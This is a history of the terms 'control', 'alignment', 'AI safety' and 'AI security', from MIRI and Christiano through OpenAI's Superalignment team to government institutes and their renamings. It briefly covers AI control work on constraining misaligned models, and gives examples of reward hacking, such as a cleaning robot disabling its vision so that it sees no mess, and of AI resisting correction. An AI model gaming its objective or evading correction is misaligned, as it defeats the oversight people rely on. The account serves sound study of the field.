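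The case for the word "control" is that it plainly names what people stand to lose and leaves open whether anyone can give a machine good values. Paul Christiano, who took part in MIRI's 2012 workshop, called his blog "AI Control" after Bostrom's usage, then switched to "alignment" when several colleagues said they disliked the older term. He had no strong feelings about the choice, so the new name is unlikely to have changed his research much. But he distinguished the two terms, describing the control problem as coping with the possibility that an AI's preferences differ from its operator's. Alignment is one way to do that, by preventing the difference from arising, and it leaves out precautions such as confining the AI to a secure box.

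Since 2023 researchers have also used "AI control" more narrowly, for work on limiting the harm that AI models could do if they were misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals their developers did not intend. This is close to Bostrom's capability control, so "control" now refers both to the whole problem and to one type of remedy. The newer work is mainly about models that companies already run or expect to build soon, and it does not depend on one system gaining a decisive lead. Nonprofit research groups took up this work first, followed by safety teams at AI companies and Britain's AI Security Institute, with money from philanthropic donors and the British government. Some people who care about the same risks think the work makes models look safer than they are and leaves the problem of their goals unsolved.

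## Alignment: from a 2014 research agenda to company teams

In late 2014 MIRI was drafting a technical research agenda. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, later found that the drafts used "Friendly AI" as of 23 October and "aligned AI" by 20 November. MIRI released the agenda on 23 December with *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals".

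Accounts differ on where the word came from. Bensinger recalled that Stuart Russell suggested it to MIRI in 2014, but someone who later asked Russell at a public event reported that he denied coining it. The dates fit some influence from Russell. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 14 November 2014) called for intelligence "provably aligned with human values" and described a "value alignment problem". But Bensinger also found that MIRI had used phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers" before the switch, and Shapiro and Shachter had written about "value alignment" in a little-cited 2002 conference paper. Russell may well have recommended the term without considering it his own.

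A member of MIRI later explained that the institute wanted a more neutral name than "Friendly AI", which made the problem sound as if it were only about giving a machine good values. In November 2014, a commenter on Less Wrong discussing Russell's essay offered MIRI what he called a branding suggestion. He argued that a firm with a stock-trading program that rewrites itself would want proof that the program will still try to make money, and would rather deal with an institute for preserving goals than with one for friendliness.

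The new name hardly changed the research. Four of the agenda's six topics concerned the design of reliable agents, including the old question of how a system can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. Another of the four was decision theory, which Soares and Fallenstein illustrated with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself cannot influence the copy, so by standard causal reasoning it should defect. But the copy will make the same choice, so the agent would do better by cooperating.

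Soares and Fallenstein wanted theory to come before practice because they did not trust tests. They cited an experiment in which a search algorithm, set to design an oscillator, turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have produced that design. In July 2016 MIRI retitled the agenda to distinguish it from a second one, on aligning machine learning systems. The second agenda had eight topics, several of which already interested machine learning researchers.

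### Four meanings of the word

Russell's "value alignment" refers to the match between a machine's objective and what people care about. Russell warned that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values, and the result may be terrible if people care about one of those. If a car's only objective is to minimise travel time, for instance, it won't take its passengers' comfort into account. In another essay for the website Edge, Russell noted that household robots and self-driving cars would also need a good deal of the human value system.

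Yudkowsky used "AI alignment" much more broadly, for the whole research topic of how to develop advanced machines so that running them produces good outcomes in the real world. He included the debate over how quickly an AI might gain abilities. He also preferred the term to "AI safety", arguing that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that stay up.

Paul Christiano settled on a narrower meaning of "alignment" after he stopped using the word "control". A grant from the Future of Life Institute had supported his "AI Control" blog, according to its listing on the Alignment Forum. In November 2016, *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"* (Christiano, 2016) treated the three terms as increasingly specific and reserved "alignment" for building systems that share human preferences. He switched terms in 2017, when Bensinger objected to "control" in an email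 discussion and proposed "alignment" for Bostrom's second principal–agent problem, between developers and their AI.

Christiano (2018) then published *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, which defines an AI as aligned with an operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Under this definition, an assistant that buys apples because it believes H likes them is aligned even if H prefers oranges. Better knowledge would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. In December 2018, Carroll's *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* found no single accepted definition but noted that Christiano's had gained a fair amount of traction.

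Companies have mostly used "alignment" to describe how a system behaves. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a minimal definition, under which a system is aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. Recent working definitions from OpenAI and the evaluation group METR are stricter. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), they count unauthorised or deceptive behaviour as misalignment even when it does no harm.

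A hypothetical case shows how much these meanings differ. A man asks an AI assistant to write a fake message from his grandmother's bank so that he can empty her account. The assistant writes it, and she loses her savings.

| Meaning | Test | Is the assistant aligned? |
|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | Does it serve the preferences of the people affected? | No, because the grandmother's preferences count |
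| MIRI's broad sense | Does running it produce good outcomes? | No, though MIRI had far larger outcomes in mind |
| Intent alignment | Is it trying to do what its operator wants? | Yes if the operator is the man; no if it is a company that forbids fraud |
| Company usage | Does it behave as specified? | Yes if the specification is to complete users' tasks; no if it is to refuse fraud |

Suppose the assistant tries just as hard but misspells the bank's name, and the grandmother deletes the message and keeps her money. Judged by outcome, the assistant looks better than before, although the only change in it is worse spelling. Christiano's definition gives the same answer in both cases. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* objects to judging by outcomes for related reasons: it is unclear how long to wait before judging, and people can decide afterwards what the system was supposed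 to do. The paper recommends fixing the target in advance.

### Why the word suited machine learning

A researcher who trains models needs an objective, a quantity that training can raise or lower. Asking whether a machine is friendly does not supply one, but asking whether its behaviour matches what the user intended comes close. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, framed "the agent alignment problem" in almost those words. It proposed to solve the problem with reward modelling, in which the agent trains to earn high scores from a model of its users' preferences.

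In the usual form of this method for language models, people compare two answers to the same question. If the reward model gives the answers scores *a* and *b*, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Scores of 2 and 0 give about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the comparisons people made, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. Researchers can measure progress at each stage, which they could not do for most of MIRI's 2014 topics.

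Alignment techniques became more important as language models improved. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who was a founding research director of Britain's AI safety institute, describes the change that came with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next word of text from the internet. Given "Strawberry -> Fraise", "Orange -> Orange" and "Apple ->", it would supply "Pomme", but it did not follow plain instructions. Alignment techniques got it to do, on request, many tasks it was already capable of. Krueger writes that problems his colleagues had dismissed as nonsense became central to AI almost overnight.

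By then the name had already spread among people who worried about AI. A newsletter on alignment began in April 2018, the Alignment Forum opened that July, and Wikipedia's editors replaced "motivation control" with "alignment" in April 2020, shortly before GPT-3 appeared. Language models therefore don't explain why the existing community adopted the word. Outsiders took it up later, when they had models that visibly failed to do what people asked. They would probably have wanted training to fix this under any name, but the word made it natural to count that training as progress on the older problem.

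Whether learning from human feedback was progress on alignment depends on how alignment is defined. The method improves behaviour that people can see and judge, which is what alignment requires as the companies use the word. Christiano's definition concerns what a system is trying to do, and he warned against assuming that a system wants whatever its training rewarded. He pointed out that evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that people are motivated to maximise it.

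### Grants and company teams

The first large grants for alignment went to universities. The Future of Life Institute reported that in 2016 Open Philanthropy gave more than $5.5 million for Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which had value alignment among its main objectives. The Berkeley centre and Bostrom's institute at Oxford also led a project on the "value alignment problem", a name the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence took from Russell.

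By 2017, Christiano was offering funding at his own discretion to a different sort of applicant. He wrote in *AI alignment topics* that he expected to support either subjects outside the usual research in machine learning or people with unusual backgrounds. His list ranged from training an AI to help its overseer evaluate it to asking how anyone could define the "right" behaviour for an AI. He later ran a team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models, as he told the podcast AXRP (2021).

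In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Leike, who had moved there from DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team would try to ensure within four years that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. The announcement called this "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and urged successful machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to switch. That appeal would have been hard to make under the name "Friendly AI", though OpenAI's salaries and computers must have been a large part of the attraction.

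The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on a vast scale. People would not be able to check its work unaided, so other AI systems would help them. The team would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. Almost none of this resembles MIRI's 2014 agenda, although the goal of both was to align a superintelligence. Soares and Fallenstein had also considered handing research over to early smarter-than-human systems, but they wanted people to first solve whatever was needed to trust those systems.

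OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the four years. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike put the deadline at mid-2027. The pledge was for a fixed amount, which would be only 2% of OpenAI's computing power if the total grew tenfold. In December 2023 the company added $10 million in grants for outside researchers.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote on leaving that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. A prominent name and a public pledge had evidently not protected the team's work from competition inside the company.

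Alignment teams continued at other companies. Leike joined Anthropic, where he leads alignment research, and Google DeepMind has a team for the safety and alignment of advanced AI. OpenAI used the word more broadly still in September 2024, when it set up a Mission Alignment team to promote the company's stated mission. It disbanded that team in February 2026. Outside the companies, the largest new fund to use the word is the Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute launched in 2025.

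### Does alignment mean preventing catastrophe?

Krueger has objected for years to treating "alignment" as another word for preventing an existential catastrophe. In 2020 he and Andrew Critch of Berkeley proposed "existential safety" as the name for the larger goal. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) welcomed the distinction. In early 2023 Krueger argued that a system could do exactly what its operator intends and still leave the world in danger. A modest improvement in alignment might mainly increase demand for AI. Governments could also reduce the danger in ways unrelated to a model's goals, such as agreements with one another.

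In later essays, Krueger adds that the word "alignment" makes things look safer than they are. He writes that when a company calls a model aligned, it usually means that the model seems aligned to its staff, and that proving a model is aligned may be harder than aligning it. The word also leaves open how aligned a system has to be before anyone can trust it with power. AI systems might also be faithfully aligned with institutions, such as companies, that pursue profit and do not fundamentally care about people. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, he recalls a researcher telling him that they "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". He thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

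His criticism fits some uses of the word better than others. OpenAI said in its 2023 announcement that managing the risks would also require new institutions for governance, and it listed misuse, bias and economic disruption as separate work. Christiano's definition also does not imply that aligned AI will turn out well. Supporters of the narrow sense can reply that it is useful because it picks out one problem, and that using it does not require believing that this problem is the only one.

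Wei Dai, who devised the updateless decision theory that MIRI's visitors had worked on, wanted to keep the broad sense of "alignment". He argued that MIRI had used it first and that the Alignment Forum had taken its name from it. More importantly, he thought the narrow sense led people to overlook urgent problems by reclassifying them as matters of competence. An AI that sincerely tried to help, and so was aligned in Christiano's sense, might still corrupt the values it was meant to serve by inventing irresistible new addictions or persuading people of moral arguments that are wrong.

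Christiano agreed that the danger was real and that nobody should use a definition to demote a rival's research. He withdrew a remark in his own article that had come close to doing so. But he thought Yudkowsky's definition was hopelessly broad, because almost everyone in AI believes their work helps to produce good outcomes, and even a better weather forecast would qualify. He also disputed the history, because MIRI's 2014 definition was nearly the same as his and almost everything MIRI worked on fit the narrow sense.

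In a rough calculation to compare priorities, Christiano put the chance that AI would become solidly superhuman within the equivalent of 20 years at more than one in three, and guessed that alignment failures would then destroy about 20% of the future's value. That comes to ⅓ × 20% ÷ 20, or about 0.3% of the future's value per year. He thought work on how human values change was perhaps ten times less cost-effective, though he said he would gladly fund it. The two men's real disagreement was over these estimates, and no choice of definition could settle it. To avoid confusion, Christiano began to write "intent alignment" for what he meant.

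Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, preferred to call the field "AGI safety" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). He argued that engineers, politicians and military leaders already know what safety is, while "alignment" means nothing to them when they first hear it. Much of the field's work, such as confining an AI or forecasting its arrival, is also not alignment. Byrnes and one of his readers each offered limited evidence about how the military sees the word "safety". The reader said that, according to a friend who had visited Washington, military leaders distinctly disliked it. Byrnes pointed to research programmes with the word in their names at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

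Byrnes acknowledged an oddity in his term. If a murderer used an AGI to kill everyone and the AGI worked exactly as designed, "AGI safety" in his sense would have succeeded. He compared the term to "nuclear weapons safety", which covers accidents but not a launch that a government has ordered.

### Whose values?

A model has to be aligned with someone or something, but people often call a model "aligned" without saying with whom or what. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) includes "alignment" among AI terms that have both a technical and an everyday meaning, which lets speakers switch between the two. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, quotes Christiano's related worry that if companies present cautious, inoffensive chatbots as triumphs of alignment, people who find the chatbots annoying may turn against the whole idea of alignment.

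The magazine editor Nathan Gardels had raised his own version of the objection, writing that people share no single conception of the good life that a machine could be aligned with. In *Human-Compatible AI*, he recounts Russell's reply that nobody Russell knew in the field intended to install one. Russell used "value" as economists do, to mean how much a person wants anything "from pizza to paradise". He had come to prefer the word "preferences" because it sounds less like morality. He said a machine could learn a separate model of each person's preferences, with billions of models if necessary.

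This means that no one group's moral code has to go into every machine, but it leaves open what a machine should do when people want incompatible things. Russell's example was an AI that adds up everyone's preferences and picks the action with the highest total, and he observed that any decision-maker, human or machine, would face the same trade-offs. But adding up preferences is itself a moral position, which people who believe in inviolable rights reject. Russell himself told Gardels that a person's right to life should always outweigh someone else's religious belief that requires killing that person.

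## AI safety: machine learning researchers and governments, 2015 to 2024

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others had founded the year before, held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. MIRI's early supporters had mostly been outsiders to AI research, but the conference's organising committee included three founders of DeepMind and senior researchers from Google and Microsoft. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the four main sessions covered AI's economic effects, when human-level AI might arrive, whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction, and law and ethics. The organisers called the event "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", but by October they were calling it an AI safety conference.

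An open letter from the conference recommended research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The Future of Life Institute counts more than 8,000 signatures and says that essentially everyone at the conference had signed by the end.

In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), two people behind the letter explained its mild wording. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the text, said he wanted to show the press that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us". He was more concerned about software that meets its goals in ways nobody anticipated. Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the institute, said the organisers wanted to present AI researchers as responsible. Within days Elon Musk, who had also signed, announced $10 million for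 research and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. Selman and Musk could both support the letter because its stated aim was AI that does what people want, and it didn't specify how bad a failure would be. These comments are good evidence of why the wording suited a broad coalition, though they don't show how many signatories would have refused a more alarming text.

Musk cited the letter as his reason for donating, saying that leading AI researchers considered AI safety important and that he agreed with them. But he had been warning about AI since 2014, so the letter probably mattered to him mainly because it showed that respectable researchers would take the money.

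### The first grants

The Future of Life Institute invited proposals that month for its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. It expected to spend roughly half the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education. It gave priority to research that would keep AI beneficial even if AI became far more capable. Applicants could meet this condition without studying superintelligence, by working on a near-term problem whose solution was likely to be a first step toward a long-term one.

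Nearly 300 teams applied for grants from the Future of Life Institute. In July the institute announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million, in *$11M AI safety research program launched*. It later gave the total as $6.5 million. Of this, $1.5 million went to a centre for AI policy under Nick Bostrom. Three projects tried to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Others dealt with legal liability, autonomous weapons and AI's effects on the economy. MIRI received a grant to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values.

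The winners included Tom Dietterich, then president of the main American AI association; Manuela Veloso, a past president of the same association; and Francesca Rossi, then president of the main international AI conference. Dietterich and Veloso proposed work that did not depend on any belief about superintelligence. Dietterich proposed to study how a learning system can notice that it is in a situation its designers did not foresee, and Veloso wanted AI systems to explain their decisions to people.

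Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 (included in the totals above) because it thought there were more good proposals than Musk's money could cover. It described the programme as the first set of grants explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on the subject. It also liked the programme's breadth, since nobody yet knew which lines of research would matter once AI became powerful.

Deep learning was under-represented among the winners, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the programme's terms were partly to blame. The institute had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and several applicants considered withdrawing because the proposals took so much work for so little money. Many of the winning projects received about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost.

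When Open Philanthropy reviewed the results after a year and a half, the grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or joined 87 workshops. But Open Philanthropy had become more worried about proposals that were nominally about AI safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. It also thought that eight of the grants had gone to people or organisations within effective altruism who would quite likely have pursued similar projects without the money. The broad name had attracted prominent applicants but had also made it easier for them to apply without changing what they studied.

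### Accidents in ordinary machine learning

One of the programme's reviewers was Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a co-founder of Anthropic. In June 2016 he and five colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which gave machine learning researchers a list of safety problems to work on. The paper defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of a real-world AI system, and illustrated five kinds of accident with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

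| Problem | How the robot might fail | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route | The objective ignores everything except the task |
| Reward hacking | It disables its own vision so that it sees no mess | A trick satisfies the objective |
| Scalable oversight | It throws away a phone that someone has lost | Asking people about every object costs too much |
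| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | It learns by trial and error |
| Distributional shift | It uses methods from the office on a factory floor | Its training did not resemble its new setting |

Side effects show why these problems were suitable for research. A designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything in a room that a robot might damage. A more general method is to penalise any change, measured as the distance between the room's present state and its starting state. A robot trained this way would try to stop people from changing the room. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. The robot is then not penalised for changes that people cause, but standing still is not always harmless, for example when the robot is holding a heavy box.

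Another possibility is to limit the robot's potential influence. One measure of influence, from information theory, is empowerment, or how precisely an agent's choices can determine what happens next. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that this can differ greatly from how much the choices matter. A robot that can only press or not press a button has a single bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts off the electricity to a million homes. Researchers could test ideas like these in a simulated room with the methods of the day.

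Some of the problems were old ones in new terms. Yudkowsky had worried in 2001 about an AI that seizes control of its own reward, and reward hacking is a general version of that problem. Readers could understand the new example, a robot that covers its eyes, without a theory of superintelligence, and reviewers at a machine learning conference could judge whether a proposed remedy worked.

Amodei and colleagues deliberately avoided extreme scenarios. They wrote that accidents could be discussed productively without such scenarios, which can lead to speculation that lacks precision. They placed MIRI and Bostrom's institute in a "futurist community" and described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own. They still expected the problems they had identified to become more important as AI systems grew more capable and acted with less supervision, and they thought it prudent to prepare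 for larger accidents whose likelihood was hard to judge.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defined AI safety more narrowly than the 2015 grants, whose call for proposals had covered privacy, liability and employment. The paper treated the term as the public's name for reducing the risk of accidents, and it listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and economic policy as related problems. It strongly supported work on all of these, but under its definition a researcher who studied discrimination by an algorithm was working on a related problem rather than on AI safety.

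The paper's effect on recruitment is hard to separate from that of the growth of deep learning. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that safety publications had increased every year since about 2016, and assumed the spread of deep learning was part of the reason. Researchers who were deploying neural networks would have run into distributional shift even if no one had called it a safety problem.

### Money from foundations and from government

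Funders used "AI safety" even for work that went by other names. Open Philanthropy described Stuart Russell's Berkeley centre, whose aims included value alignment, as an academic centre focused on AI safety. It gave the centre a grant in 2016 to help establish a research field and make it easier to enter. Open Philanthropy later renewed its support with $11,955,246, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

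The open letter also reached the US National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic research. Open Philanthropy understood that an official there had contacted Russell partly because of the letter. Russell then argued that one of the foundation's calls for proposals should include language similar to that in the institute's call. This is one of the few cases in which someone close to the events traced a government's wording to the letter.

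In February 2023, the National Science Foundation launched a dedicated programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. It planned to spend $20 million over two years, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. The call invited research on systems that cope with rare events and "unknown unknowns", and on methods for inspecting a model's internal logic. One failure the programme aimed to prevent was a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", a concern similar to MIRI's. Applicants had to state in plain English what safety meant for their system and then provide rigorous evidence of its safety.

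Most of the grant winners were engineers. The National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* lists 11 projects, several about robots, self-driving cars or power grids. Two dealt with generative AI. One, at Harvard, covered both the near and the long term, and the other aimed to prevent bias as well as unexpected failures. By 2023 a donor worried about existential risk and a specialist in electricity networks could take part in the same programme, each for their own reasons. But the call for proposals excluded research on protecting AI systems from attackers, which later became central to "AI security".

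### Who owns the word

Because "AI safety" covers so much, people argue about who may define it. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in facial analysis software, published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* in Wired in 2022. She objected that the movement was helping to fund the kind of system it claimed to fear. Other critics argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

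In July 2023, the journal Science published *AI safety on whose terms?*, an editorial by the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office. They objected that companies were investing in technical AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products, and that governments were about to adopt the same narrow agenda. Lazar and Nelson did not reject the name "AI safety" or deny that advanced AI is dangerous, but they called for a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it. They also argued that no small group of experts, least of all technologists alone, should decide which risks count and whose values a safe system should follow.

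The National Science Foundation's programme, for example, named criminal justice as one area where safety matters. Software that predicts reoffending could meet a precise technical specification and still support a sentencing policy that many people consider unjust. Testing the software against the specification would not reveal this problem, because the fault would lie in how a court uses the software.

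One reply to Lazar and Nelson is that democratic decisions about AI also depend on technical work, since someone has to make a system follow the values a legislature agrees on. This is compatible with their claim that technical research is insufficient. Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer another reply in *What Is AI Safety?*, which recommends using "AI safety" for all work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, so that people judge a project on bias or on catastrophe by its merits. This would end the quarrel over who belongs to the field, although the two sides would still compete for the same money.

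Roytburg and Miller provide the most detailed measurement of the divide. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences, they selected those containing at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 had only safety keywords, 2,959 had only ethics keywords and 609 had both. They then labelled each author based on their papers and mapped who had written with whom, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, compared with about 50% if two camps of equal size had mixed at random.

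Part of this separation comes from the method. Two people who write a safety paper together are both assigned its safety keywords, which pushes them toward the same label. Someone whose papers contain only safety keywords cannot have written one with someone whose papers contain only ethics keywords, so any link between the camps must involve an author who has used both vocabularies. Such authors make up 51% of the people in the network. The calculation seems to have sorted them into one camp or the other, which makes the field look more divided than it is.

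The study's abstract also misstates its most striking result, attributing more than 85% of the connections between the camps to 5% of papers. The results table instead shows that the 5% of authors with the most connections lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the share was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect almost everyone in this network, so the concentration is weak evidence about relations between safety and ethics in particular.

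Other results suggest a modest distance between the two groups. Chains of five or fewer co-author steps connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% under random labels. But they connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers were less connected to one another than to safety researchers.

Keywords are also an unreliable guide to what a paper is about. "Interpretability" counts as a safety word and "transparency" as an ethics word, although Roytburg and Miller note that both concern how hard it is to see how a model works. In their test on 225 papers sorted by hand, the keywords found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but wrongly flagged 41% of other papers as safety and 56% as ethics. The language model later removed many of these mistakes, but keywords alone still determined which camp a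 paper was assigned to.

The review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh has nearly the opposite bias. They searched for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", then narrowed 2,783 results to 383. The most common risk in these papers was noisy or unusual data, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes AI systems resisting correction. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, so a search for it finds many papers on noisy data. The review also left out web forums and most papers that had not been peer reviewed, where much of the discussion of extreme risks takes place. Many of the engineers whose papers were counted may never have called their work "AI safety".

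### Bletchley and the first institutes

On 1 and 2 November 2023, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. Elon Musk attended, as did representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed that governments should have a role in testing the most advanced models.

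The declaration warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models, but it also mentioned human rights, fairness, bias and privacy. The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, drew on this wider list of concerns in a speech in London during the summit. She asked whether a faulty algorithm that cuts off an elderly man's health care is not existential for him, and said that governments had to deal with the full range of risks. More than 100 campaigners and organisations, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, had already written to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to complain that the summit shut out the workers and communities whom AI affected most. They were also asking for AI to be safe, but they wanted a different guest list and agenda.

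Roytburg and Miller argue that governments have since inherited the divide between the two research fields. They say major international reports on AI safety focus on technical control and existential risk and largely neglect bias and fairness, and they cite the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which the summit commissioned. That edition did cover bias, so their claim is too strong.

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes at the time of the summit. Britain's grew out of a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards, and Congress gave it up to $10 million in 2024. More than 200 companies, universities and other organisations joined a consortium to support its work. Japan set up an institute in February 2024,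 and Canada followed in November with C$50 million over five years. An international network of ten members, including Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, first met in San Francisco that same month.

The new institutes recruited from the community that had formed around the 2015 grants. Paul Christiano, who had received one of those grants and helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. The paper had thanked Geoffrey Irving for discussions and David Krueger for feedback, and both later served as research directors at the British institute.

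Officials had practical reasons to like the word "safety". Governments already regulate the safety of food, medicines and aircraft, so a minister could use the word without explaining a theory of machine intelligence. A government could also use it to take the risk of catastrophe seriously without appearing hostile to the industry, since people generally want products to be both useful and safe. Nor did using the word commit anyone to a view about which harms mattered most. Britain's definition covered deliberate and accidental harm, whether physical, psychological or economic, on any scale from one person to the whole world. China could sign a declaration about safety more easily than one about, say, democratic oversight of AI.

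These advantages help explain the size of the coalition at Bletchley, but not why governments acted when they did. ChatGPT had made the technology famous a year earlier, and in May 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies had publicly warned that it might cause human extinction. In Britain the money also came before the name, since Sunak's government had announced the £100 million in April 2023 for what it then called the Foundation Model Taskforce.

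## AI security: what changed when governments dropped the word safety

Fifteen months after the Bletchley summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Over the next fifteen months, the American institute, the international network and the consortium run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also dropped "safety" from their names, but none of them replaced it with "security".

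| | British institute | US institute | International network | NIST consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 14 February 2025 | 3 June 2025 | December 2025 | May 2026 |
| Old name | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | AI Safety Consortium |
| New name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Artificial Intelligence Consortium |
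| Reason given | Focus on serious risks with security implications | Innovation, with systems kept secure | Keeping the science of testing up with AI | Wider goals |
| Partners | Home Office, defence and cyber agencies | Defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | The same ten members | About 200 at its launch, now open to more |
| Topics added | Criminal misuse | Adversaries' AI, foreign regulation | None named | Innovation and adoption |
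| Topics dropped | Bias, freedom of speech | None named | None named | Fairness (in March 2025) |
| Budget | £66 million, then £60 million a year | Up to $10 million in 2024, no new figure announced | No figure announced | No figure announced |

### The four renamings

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* linked the name to weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and the institute would draw on the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. In the same press release, Kyle promised a "renewed focus" and said the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said the focus had been on security from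 the start.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, he wrote, because his department was addressing those through other programmes, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge. It would still cover the misuse of AI models by malicious people, and the older fear that risks might come "from the models themselves".

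The new name did not bring a larger budget. Research plans from DSIT, Kyle's department, allot the institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. The four-year total of £240 million matches the settlement that Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025. Perhaps an institute still named for safety would have received less, but there is no sign of that in the figures.

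The American institute nearly kept the word "safety" in its name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* cited two people who knew of the plan, one of whom had seen an early draft of the press release. The draft gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then announced a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He nonetheless gave CAISI mostly national security work. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare American systems with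 those of adversaries, look for back doors in foreign models, and resist foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome.

NIST had already changed what it asked of outside researchers. In March 2025, Will Knight reported in Wired that the agency had sent its consortium members a revised research agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The earlier agreement had encouraged work on models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth.

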